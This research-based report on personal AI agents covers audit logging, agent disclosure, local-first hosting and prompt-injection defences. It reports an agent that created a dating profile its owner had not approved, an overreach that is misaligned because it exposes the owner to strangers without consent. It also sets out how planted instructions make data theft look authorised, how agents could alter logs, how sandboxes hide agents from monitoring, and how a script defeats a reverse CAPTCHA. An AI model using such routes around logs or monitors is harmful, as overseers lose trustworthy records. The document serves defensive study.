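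The ledger seems to fix only part of the problem Ge found. *Audit history* describes no hash chain or outside checkpoint for the ledger's rows. With the sandbox off, an agent that runs shell commands on the Gateway's machine could probably alter the database about as easily as a log file. Turning on the sandbox would help. Exporting the log data would also help, because the agent can't easily change a copy on another machine.

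### When a theft looks like ordinary work

Even a complete and unaltered log can make an attack look legitimate. Anthropic warns that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The agent used the right account, a valid token and a permitted tool. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

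Anthropic says that no signal remains afterwards, which is true of a log that only lists calls. A log that also kept what the agent had read would probably contain the planted instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the agent's full context in tamper-proof form, since the manipulated text may exist only briefly. The model's written reasoning can also help, although Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output.

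A separate record of approvals also helps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each write a separate log.

- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and on the attachment's fingerprint, so the agent followed the rule.
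- For another, the agent's log records that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server issued no permission. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false.
- For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can decide.
- A further email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log. The agent may have sent it, or a person may have used the same account.

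One clear exception disproves the firm's claim, but confirming it means matching every email in the period. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the approver understood the request.

### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies run endpoint detection software on staff computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The virtual machine also keeps the detection software out, so the software detects only a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it.

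Anthropic first let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is "not the same as live monitoring". A theft can take seconds, so a log read the next morning helps with the clean-up but can't stop the theft. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* adds that Cowork exports no events until an administrator sets a destination. A later beta feature, described in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, gives companies full session transcripts tied to verified users. Anthropic's *Visibility* points out that nobody can fill gaps in these records later, so companies have to switch on recording before staff get access.

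A company can strongly isolate an agent and still monitor what crosses its boundary. Dai and colleagues' ledger sat at that boundary and recorded everything that passed between the agent and the model. Cowork's network traffic also passes through a proxy, which could record what leaves the virtual machine. Security teams still couldn't see what happens inside the virtual machine, but they could see most of what affects other people.

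### How OpenAI logs Codex

OpenAI says that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing, but not why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions. When endpoint software raises an alert at OpenAI, an AI triage agent reads these logs and reports to the security team whether Codex appears to have behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or done something that needs investigation.

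| Question | OpenClaw's ledger by default | Codex's logs as OpenAI uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Agent and run | Session activity and model |
| For whom? | Not recorded | User account |
| Under which permission? | Approvals, stored separately | Approval and network decisions |
| On what input? | Not recorded | User's prompts and tool results |
| With what result? | Outcome code | Tool results |

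The Codex logs would be much more useful for investigating the stolen contacts, because the stranger's email would probably appear among the tool results. Reading those logs would also expose the triage agent to the attacker's text. Anthropic had this problem after its February exercise with the stolen cloud credentials. Staff shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

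Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. OpenAI offers business customers compliance logs, which its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes as immutable files. An agent on an employee's laptop shouldn't be able to change these logs, but in a dispute with OpenAI, OpenAI would be supplying the evidence about its own product. OpenAI's *Governance* says that Codex's compliance logs last up to 30 days and leave out use through an API key, which programs use in place of a ChatGPT login.

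### What logging costs in privacy

The details that make a log useful to an investigator also make it intrusive. A log that keeps everything the agent reads will contain the stranger's email, along with Ana's letters and messages from your doctor. The people who wrote to you didn't agree to have their messages logged, and most of them won't know you use an agent.

Audit trails can also expose information about employees. Cowork's exports include users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, even when an administrator has chosen not to capture content. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to study how staff are adopting the product and which tools they use. It is reasonable for a company to want this information, but staff might not expect it to come from a security log.

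Replacing names with codes only partly protects the people in an audit trail. In its optional message records, OpenClaw replaces account and contact identifiers with codes made using a secret key, but it keeps the key in the same database. Someone who copied the database could use the key to check whether a particular phone number appears in the records. OpenClaw calls its approach "correlation, not anonymization". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

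A more promising approach is to record the fact of an action separately from its content. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log whose chain covers fingerprints of the content instead of the encrypted content. The operator can erase the content after a set period, and the chain can still be verified. The fingerprint of a short message such as "yes" is easy to guess, so the software should mix in a random value and erase that value too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts each event so that the operator can disclose one to an investigator without revealing the rest.

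Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer after an incident or, from the start, for riskier work such as making purchases. This seems a sensible default, with a sparser record of actions and approvals kept for longer. It won't suit everyone, because even a list of who wrote to a journalist, and when, could expose a source. A company also shouldn't publish everything it keeps. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force its secrets into an incident report.

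### Who should hold the records

The operator needs the detailed log to run the agent, but may want to change or delete it if the agent harms someone else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log doesn't remove this problem if the operator controls it. The model's vendor can provide a useful second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one vendor's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their own ledger exactly. But a vendor has its own interests if its model was at fault, and a model that runs on the user's machine leaves no vendor copy. Mail services and banks also keep records of what they delivered or paid, which the agent can't rewrite.

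In a company, the security team should hold the detailed log, separately from the people who run the agent. A mail or network gateway should write a second record, and an outside party should hold checkpoints. A checkpoint is only a fingerprint, so its holder learns almost nothing about the content. A home user could get much of the same protection if the platform sent a daily checkpoint to a timestamping service. This would cost very little, and platforms could reasonably do it by default. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

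Ezell and colleagues say that, besides the log, investigators need documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. For the stolen contacts, they would need the full prompt and the tool call, along with the exact model version and settings, the skills and memory files in use that day, and the credential the sending tool used.

Outsiders rarely get this much information. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues found that the public accounts lacked the information needed to establish why Copilot followed the email's instructions or whether the fix was adequate.

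If your own agent had leaked your contacts, you would first copy the machine's disk, before anyone reset the agent or the 30 days ran out. You would then ask the mail provider and the model's vendor for their records and compare them with the agent's log. A message that only the provider recorded suggests a gap in the log, and one that appears only in the log may be invented. If a necessary record is missing, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends reporting the question as undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it. Here, the provider's copy of the sent message would probably prove that the contacts went to the stranger. To show that a planted instruction caused the leak, and not the agent's own mistake, you would also need the stranger's original email or a log of what the agent had read.

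## Disclosing the humans behind an agent

If your agent leaks your contacts, you can at least read its logs, but the friends who then receive scam messages can't. They may not know whether a person or an agent wrote to them, or whose agent it was. Disclosure would help them, but people who ask for it can mean different things.

Suppose an agent's account on a forum says that a restaurant gave its owner food poisoning. The restaurant might want to know:

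- whether the account belongs to an AI
- whether a person wrote the post or told the agent to write it
- who operates the agent
- whether that person approved this particular post.

An honest answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A rival restaurant could type the post into an account correctly labelled as an AI. An agent could also invent the story without its owner's knowledge while displaying the owner's real name. The restaurant the post is about mainly needs to reach the operator to get it corrected, and an AI label doesn't help with that.

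### What Moltbook knew about its owners

Moltbook asked who operated each agent. According to a copy of its joining instructions hosted by LM Studio, a new agent receives a link to pass to its owner. The owner confirms an email address and then posts a verification message on X. The agent's public profile shows the owner's X account.

In the exposed database, Wiz found about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of roughly 88 per owner. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so anyone with a short script could create as many agents as they liked. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

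The average of 88 agents per owner poorly describes the agents that posted. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million agents registered on Moltbook had ever posted when they collected the data on 2 February. That is an average of little more than one posting agent per owner, out of 88. A few owners may still have run large fleets.

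Of the agents that had posted, 85 per cent had a linked X account. But the roughly 207,000 agents that Moltbook listed as human-verified in June were only 7 per cent of those registered. Both figures can be right if most unclaimed agents never post. "Human-verified" seems to mean only that somebody has claimed the agent, so the label doesn't identify who writes its posts.

A linked X account may not identify the person behind an agent either. Luo and colleagues retrieved the X profiles linked to 17,739 agents, and 39 per cent of the profiles showed no original posts except messages claiming an agent. The researchers did not count replies or reposts, so some of these profiles probably belong to people who post nothing else. But a new account opened just to claim an agent would look the same.

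### Why a script passes the reverse CAPTCHA

At first Moltbook had no way to check that an AI was posting. Agents post by sending a web request with their access token, and a person can send the same request. According to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*, Wired journalist Reece Rogers joined as an agent called ReeceMolty. A security researcher also went undercover for Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* and found mostly spam and scams. Ordinary scripts could post too. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that an account called Hackerclaw posted 4,999 messages in one minute on 31 January.

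In February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA. A normal CAPTCHA sets a task that is easy for people and hard for software, such as picking the traffic lights in photos. Moltbook's version sets a lobster-themed maths problem in garbled text, with a short time limit. A language model can read the text and reply almost at once, while most people would run out of time.

A person can get past Moltbook's puzzle with a script. The script submits a post the person wrote, passes the puzzle it receives in reply to a language model, and returns the model's answer before time runs out. Moltbook then publishes the person's words as an agent's. The correct answer proves that the sender had access to a language model, which almost anyone can get, but not that the model wrote the post.

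Moltbook's data gives each post a verification status of verified, pending, failed or bypassed (*Form Without Function*, 2026). But Lai, Woemmel and colleagues point out in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) that Moltbook doesn't record whether users drafted or edited their agents' posts.

A harder puzzle wouldn't help, because the script could pass it to a better model. Even if the model's vendor signed all of its output, a person could get their own words signed by asking the model to repeat them exactly. Whether a person is behind a post is therefore the hardest of the four questions to settle technically, and a site mostly has to rely on what the operator declares.

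### Estimating the human share from timing

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule to check the site, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at fairly regular intervals and one that a person prompts to post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

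If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours, the average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.63 and the CoV is about 0.16. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6 and the CoV is 1.5. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered two weeks and 55,932 accounts, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times and could be classified. Of those 9,838, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear; the percentages count accounts rather than posts. Most accounts had posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group made up only about a tenth of all accounts.

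The 54.8 per cent is probably too high, because an agent can post irregularly without any prompting. *Autoreflection* (2026) observes that an agent may respond to a mention, retry after an error, choose not to post, or stop because its owner's laptop is off. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook every half hour and posts after one check in ten, at random. Its CoV is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, which Li would class as unclear. If its owner also shuts the laptop for eight hours every night, the CoV rises to about 1.03, and the agent counts as human-influenced even though nobody prompted its posts.

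Regular timing is better evidence of automation, but it shows only that software triggered the posts. A person could have written and scheduled them.

Li's main check on the method uses the 44-hour shutdown that followed the database breach. Moltbook reset every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But the first agents back probably tended to belong to owners who were watching the site closely, and who don't necessarily write their agents' posts. Li also explains a later rise in accounts with regular timing by saying that they needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the statement that every agent's token was reset.

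The paper's best-known finding is that no clearly autonomous account started any of six themes that made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. However, Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that started them. Since 15.3 per cent of classifiable accounts were autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

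Individual cases are more convincing. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

It's also unclear what should count as a human-driven post. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of unusually distinctive agents and found that about two-thirds changed their agent's set-up at least once a week. One owner they interviewed had started his agent on food affordability and moved it towards finance when its replies became repetitive. The agent wrote the later posts about finance, but its owner had chosen the subject, so a label saying "human" or "AI" would leave out one of their contributions.

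The true share of human-driven posts on Moltbook is therefore unknown. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents up to the end of March, also concludes that outsiders can't tell whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

### A dating profile its owner hadn't asked for

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what it could do. He then found that the agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and was screening candidates. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), he was looking for love but said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

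More openness about the agent wouldn't have prevented this. MoltMatch was openly a site for agents, and the agent belonged to the person it described, but he hadn't given his approval. The agent arguably followed his instruction, since MoltMatch was another platform, but few people who say "other platforms" mean a dating site. The agent treated broad permission to explore as consent to present him to strangers as available.

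One of the site's most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who told the news agency AFP that she had no agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. If so, the site linked the agent to an owner as designed, but that owner didn't exist.

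The two cases need different checks. The student needed the site to ask him, through a channel his agent didn't control, whether he wanted the profile published. Chong needed the site to compare the photos with a live picture of whoever was signing up. A dating site could reasonably require both checks, because its users will have to meet in person anyway.

### What signatures and credentials can prove

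Several technical methods could give better answers than a link to an X account.

| Method | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner verification | Someone who controls a given email or social media account claimed the agent | The account may be fake, bought or stolen |
| Signed agent identity | The same key signed all of an agent's posts | Anyone who has the key can sign, including a person or a thief |
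| Signed web request | Software with a known operator's key sent the request | It may identify a company but not the customer, and other agents can leave requests unsigned |
| Anonymous personhood credential | A real person, counted once, authorised the agent | People can sell or lend credentials, and issuers make mistakes |
| Signed approval | Someone with the owner's key approved this exact action | The owner may approve without reading |

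A digital signature uses two linked keys. The agent's software signs a post with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the post, the check fails. Moltbook relied on tokens that it stored itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with a valid token could act as the agent it belonged to. If each private key had stayed on its owner's machine, someone who stole the database couldn't have signed new posts as existing agents. Readers' software could also have detected edits to old posts, if it had obtained the public keys from somewhere other than that database.

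Signed web requests use the same method for website visits. The operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs details of each request, such as the destination and the time. A shop can then check whether a request made in the name of OpenAI's agent really came from it. This works well for agents that run on a vendor's servers. An OpenClaw agent at home has no vendor to vouch for it, so its owner would have to publish a key. The shop would still have to decide whether to trust an unknown owner.

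Personhood credentials separate being a real person from being a named one. An issuer checks each person once, perhaps by a passport or a face scan, and gives them a secret s. For each site, the person's software computes a code from that secret:

code = H(s, site)

H is a hash function, like the one that links the entries in a tamper-evident log. The software also produces a cryptographic proof that the code comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. A person always gets the same code on one site, so the site can ban them or limit how many agents they register. Their code is different on every other site, so sites can't use the codes to match their users. With a limit of five agents per person, Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have registered at most 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

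Realeyes, which sells face checks, proposes something similar for agents. It says it deletes the original image within a second, leaving "nothing in the database worth stealing". But a company has to keep data derived from each face to recognise someone who tries to register twice. If that data leaks, people can't change their faces as they would a password. Face checks also exclude people who can't or won't take them.

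Signed approvals would come closest to preventing the student's problem. His phone could show him the dating profile and sign its exact text if he agreed, and the site would publish only the signed text. That would be worth the trouble for dating profiles, contracts and large payments. But if he had to sign every forum comment, he would probably soon approve them without reading, as most people do with permission prompts.

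### The case for pseudonyms

People have good reasons to run an agent anonymously. Someone might use one to ask about an illness, look for another job or criticise a government. Naming the owner also makes an agent's mistakes more damaging. Luo and colleagues used a language model to search the posts of 10,659 agents with known owners and found that 34.6 per cent had revealed sensitive information about the owner that wasn't in the agent's public description. The information ranged from their jobs to their health and finances. Because Moltbook displayed the owner's X account, readers could connect each disclosure to a particular account and often to a person.

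The agents whose posts most resembled their owners' were also more likely to reveal such things. This suggests that the knowledge that makes a personal agent useful also makes it more likely to reveal private information, although the study can't prove causation. Collecting owners' names also risks exposing them. Moltbook meant to keep agent owners' email addresses private, but they were in the database it left open.

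Supporters of disclosure reply that pseudonyms leave victims with nobody to complain to. Chong wanted the profile taken down, but the trail seems to have ended at a fake account. Agents can also post far more than a person writing anonymously. Hackerclaw posted almost 5,000 messages in a minute. Readers could mistake one operator with a thousand agents for a thousand people who agree.

Personhood credentials deal with the problem of scale without naming anyone, because a site can limit or ban a person it can't identify. But they don't give a victim anyone to sue, because that requires someone to know who the operator is. The site could hold only the operator's pseudonym while a separate issuer held the name. A thief would then have to break into both to connect them, but a court could order both to cooperate. A dissident might reasonably refuse to trust that arrangement, since the government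 they are criticising could control the court.

How much to disclose therefore depends on what the agent does. For ordinary posts, an AI label and a limit on agents per person seem enough, and publicly naming the person behind the agent would do more harm than good. An agent that takes payments, signs contracts or presents itself as a particular person can cause losses that someone has to repay, so the site should be able to identify who is responsible, even if the public can't.

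### What disclosure law requires

Disclosure law mostly covers the simplest of the four questions, whether an AI is involved. The main rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

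Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. An amendment agreed in 2026 gave providers of systems on the market before August until 2 December to comply with this requirement. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

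The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules but not from Article 50, so OpenClaw's licence doesn't exempt it from that article. The duties on users are narrower, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If your personal agent writes to your brother, the system's provider is responsible for making sure he is told he is dealing with an AI. That rule is awkward to apply when the message comes from your own account, in your name, through software you have modified.

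Article 50 doesn't require anyone to name an agent's operator or to show that the operator approved an action. It targets AI passing as a person, so it does little about Rogers passing as an AI. A student in Europe with an unwanted dating profile would have to rely on other law, such as data protection.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and clear disclosure is a defence. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, so the law might not cover an operator who writes a sizeable share of the posts by hand. China goes further. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its cybersecurity law requires online services to verify the real identities of people who publish through them.

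## What running agents on one's own machine protects and what it costs

Rules that make online services verify who is behind an account also leave those services holding more personal data that could leak. Many people run OpenClaw on their own hardware because they want companies to hold less of their data and want an agent that no company can switch off. These aims resemble those of local-first software, an older idea that was originally about documents.

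### The local-first ideal

*Local-First Software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) responds to apps such as Google Docs and Trello, where the primary copy of your data is on the company's server and the copy on your laptop is a temporary duplicate. Local-first software instead keeps the primary copy on your device, and servers hold secondary copies that help you move between devices and work with other people.

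Kleppmann and colleagues set out seven ideals for software. It should respond at once, work on all your devices, work offline, let several people edit together, outlast the company that made it, keep data private and leave you in control. They use "ownership" to mean this control, not copyright. Several Google Docs users lost it in October 2017, when the service locked them out of their documents after an automated system wrongly flagged the files as abusive. Kleppmann and colleagues also argue that keeping data on your own device is more secure, because the device holds only your data, while a central database of everybody's files attracts attackers.

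OpenClaw's supporters make a similar case for agents. The agent's memory stays on the owner's machine, and Ge notes that people can read all of it without special tools. The owner can also delete everything that came from one source, such as email, and OpenClaw leaves markers that stop later processing from restoring it. Owners can switch to another vendor's model, though the results may be worse. OpenClaw itself cites an analysis that found models perform worse outside the software their makers trained them in.

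The local-first ideal suits agents less well than documents. Kleppmann and colleagues excluded banking, shopping and social networks, which they thought centralised systems served well, but people want agents to use those services. Running an agent on your own machine won't help you read your mail if your provider locks your account.

They also warned that owners are responsible for backups and protection against attacks. They thought this responsibility was worthwhile for someone writing a thesis or editing a film, but that running one's own server wasn't viable for the vast majority of users, who don't want to become system administrators. An OpenClaw Gateway is much more like a server than a word processor in that it runs all the time, accepts connections and needs frequent updates.

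### Where an email goes in three set-ups

Suppose your agent reads Ana's email about the meeting in Lyon and books you a train. If the agent runs on your machine but the model runs in the cloud, the email's text goes to the model's vendor, along with the conversation so far and any relevant notes from memory. The vendor doesn't receive the rest of your mailbox. Deleting the email from OpenClaw's memory doesn't delete any copy the vendor has kept.

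With a local model, the prompt never leaves your machine. Ana's email provider, the rail company and any search service the agent used still have the data that passed through them.

A vendor-hosted agent runs entirely on the vendor's computers. The vendor stores the conversation and usually a token for your mailbox, so it could technically access messages the agent never opened.

| | Local agent, cloud model | Local agent, local model | Vendor-hosted agent |
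|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data? | You, and the model's vendor for everything in the prompts | You | You and the vendor |
| Who can stop the agent? | You, and the vendor until you switch models | You | You and the vendor |
| Who patches it? | You patch the platform, and the vendor maintains the model | You patch the platform and replace the model | The vendor |
| What does a break-in expose? | Your files and logins, or the prompts the vendor kept | Your files and logins | Your account, or many customers' data if the vendor's central systems fail |

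In all three set-ups, connected services can read the data they handle and close your account. The table shows what each party could technically do. A vendor's contract may forbid its staff to read prompts or require the vendor to delete them quickly, but you have to trust the company to comply.

People who run an agent on their "own machine" are also often renting that machine. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) traced 2,500 addresses where OpenClaw panels were open to the internet and found 98.6 per cent of them on commercial hosting and cloud networks. Home routers usually block incoming connections, so home installations are less likely to appear in that sample, and the share among all installations must be lower. Renting a server gives another company the ability to stop the agent, and that company could technically read its disk.

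Kleppmann has since described the seven ideals as a "gradient", according to the encyclopedia article *Local-first software*. OpenClaw with a cloud model falls partway along it. The owner controls the files and the software, but this setup doesn't work offline, and it keeps the owner's data private from other companies but not from the model's vendor.

### Patches, revocation and concentrated risk

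People who host their own agents have to install each security fix themselves, whereas a hosting company can patch every customer's agent in one night. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. One release can fix many flaws, but an owner who updated monthly would still have run an agent with known flaws for much of the spring.

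One of the January flaws shows how much work falls on the owner. Techzine reports that a malicious link could steal the token that controls the agent, even if the agent accepted connections only from its own machine. OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January, and the flaw became public on 3 February. In its *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the University of Toronto asked users to install the update, and to replace their tokens and other credentials if they had visited untrusted sites while running an old version. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks. A hosting company could have installed the fix and cancelled the tokens without any action from users.

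The best available evidence on how fast owners updated is indirect. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) reports that on 9 February most exposed panels still showed one of the project's old names, with 39.5 per cent showing Clawdbot and 38.5 per cent Moltbot. The project dropped the name Clawdbot two days before it released the fix, so about two in five exposed panels very probably still lacked the fix 11 days after its release. The Moltbot panels are harder to judge because the project kept that name until the day after the fix. Owners who leave a panel open to the internet are probably also slower than average to update.

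Self-hosted software has a mixed record on patching. According to *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024), about 300,000 servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed, a serious encryption flaw, when researchers disclosed it, and 200,000 were still vulnerable six years later. But *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) found that less than 35 per cent of the website-management software on shared hosting was out of date, which it attributes partly to automatic updates and partly to owners' fear of attacks. Slow patching therefore seems to depend a good deal on how much of the updating is left to the software's owner.

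Central hosting also keeps the agent away from a person's other files. A hijacked agent in a vendor's container can reach what its user uploaded or connected, while a hijacked OpenClaw agent with the sandbox off can reach nearly everything its owner can open. According to Cruz, many users don't fully understand these risks, even though the installer warns them.

The case against hosting is that one failure can affect everyone. Suppose a million people use agents. If one company hosts all the agents and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a breach that exposes every user, the expected number of victims is 1,000 a year. If people run agents on their own machines and each has a 1-in-100 chance each year of being hacked, the expected number is 10,000. On these invented figures, hosting is ten times safer on average, but a breach would expose all million people at once. If the company's annual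 risk were 1 in 50, the expected number would be 20,000, and hosting would be worse on average too.

Running agents on their owners' machines spreads the risk less than it appears to, because the agents all run much the same code. The malicious link would have worked on any unpatched installation. But the attacker had to get each owner to open it, whereas someone who breaks into a central database can copy everything at once.

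Revocation has a similar drawback. A vendor that can cancel a stolen token or withdraw a faulty model overnight can also cut off a customer by mistake, over a commercial dispute or because a government demands it. Nobody can withdraw a model file from a home computer, which protects the owner from a vendor's decisions but also keeps an easily manipulated model in use.

### Whether local models are easier to hijack

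Keeping prompts on one's own hardware requires running the model there too, and good models need expensive hardware. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers, or a set of graphics processors costing about $30,000, for running an agent comfortably. People with ordinary hardware have to use smaller models. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for a graphics card with 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory, and one with 27 billion for a card with at least 24 gigabytes.

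OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack, and its documentation adds that local models lack the safety filters that hosted providers run. Some of the research supports the warning about smaller models. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to write industrial documents and planted instructions in the source material or the prompt. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed the planted instructions in 84 to 90 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 56 per cent and a Claude Sonnet model in 11 per cent.

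Instructions found on real websites worked much less often. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Small models followed the instructions 4.2 per cent of the time, and closed commercial models 0.6 per cent. The commercial models also pointed out the planted text in 25.1 per cent of trials, against 4.8 per cent for the small models. But medium-sized open models also followed the instructions only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a model doesn't have to be closed to resist them well.

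Neither study tested full agents, and in agents the pattern can reverse. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on the AgentDojo tasks. Attackers succeeded in 16.7 per cent of attempts, and within two families of models they succeeded more often against the larger ones. A likely reason is that the smallest models often can't carry out the user's task or the attacker's, so a low hijacking rate alone isn't a good reason to choose a model.

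*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that attackers targeting OpenClaw succeeded 37 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2, 35 per cent against Llama-4-Maverick and 31 per cent against DeepSeek-R1. The last two are open-weight, but far too large for most home computers. In a public competition with 13 leading models, attackers succeeded between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Developers might therefore be able to train small models to resist attacks better.

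A strong hosted model also gives little protection once harmful code is on the machine. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested malicious skills on OpenClaw. Skills that relied on written instructions worked only 3.3 per cent of the time with Claude Opus, but skills containing executable code worked at least 77 per cent of the time with every model.

Together, these results suggest that models small enough to run on an ordinary computer are worse at recognising planted instructions than the best hosted models. The tasks and attacks varied too much to give a usable estimate of the difference for a personal assistant.

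Rules enforced in code matter more when the model is weak, but some of the best-known designs rely on the model to write the rules. When Xu and colleagues had small models write Progent's permission rules, attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL blocked nearly every attack, but with one model, 68 per cent of the programs it needed failed to run.

The researchers' own design, CapLite, takes authorisation away from the model. A planner reads only the user's request and sets the list of actions that will change anything, such as sending a message or making a payment, before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount or destination appears in the request. If you ask the agent to write to Ana and her address appears only in an email from her, CapLite has to ask you to confirm it.

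None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 29 per cent of their tasks under attack, compared with 50 per cent without the defence. The test counted every request for confirmation as a failure, but these made up only about a tenth of the failures. More often, the small model left a necessary action out of its plan. CapLite also doesn't check the wording of a message, so planted text could still put a false arrival time in the email to Ana.

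A home user could instead have local models review each action. Ge tested a pair of models, with 9 and 14 billion parameters, and found that they blocked about 95 per cent of malicious tool calls. They also blocked between 6.0 and 9.7 per cent of harmless ones. That is at least fifteen times the rate Anthropic reports for its own reviewer, though the tests were different. Ge's attackers didn't adapt to the reviewers, so a determined attacker would probably get more malicious calls through.

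### Designs that reduce the conflict

Safe defaults take away almost none of the owner's independence, because the owner can still change them. OpenClaw now refuses connections from other machines unless a working login protects them. This guards against carelessness better than a warning. The same reasoning supports turning on a light sandbox by default.

Signed updates are harder to assess. The OpenClaw Foundation signs its releases, and people who want fewer changes can choose a slower release track, where the updater checks that it received the exact package it requested. But a signature doesn't prove that a release is safe, and owners who never install the release don't benefit from its signature.

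Automatic security updates would probably help more, as they seem to have done for websites. But they would let whoever controls the Foundation's signing key change the software on every machine, which is the kind of central power that local-first users want to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to install security fixes automatically after a day's delay, list every release publicly, and let owners pause updates. The delay would give outsiders a chance to spot a bad release, but it would also leave machines exposed to known flaws for another day.

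A separate computer or local virtual machine keeps the agent away from family photos and tax records. OpenClaw's security guidance recommends one trusted user per Gateway, preferably with a separate computer account or machine. But the project points out that enclosing the whole agent leaves its credentials and command line inside the same boundary. An agent on a spare laptop can still misuse your mailbox if you have given it access.

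Separating the credentials from the code the agent runs is safer. In OpenClaw's cloud worker design, the Gateway stays with the owner and stores the credentials and the full conversation. A temporary rented machine does the coding work, receives only part of the conversation at each turn, and keeps no copy. The owner gives up some privacy while the rented machine is running, but a break-in there exposes much less than a break-in at the Gateway.

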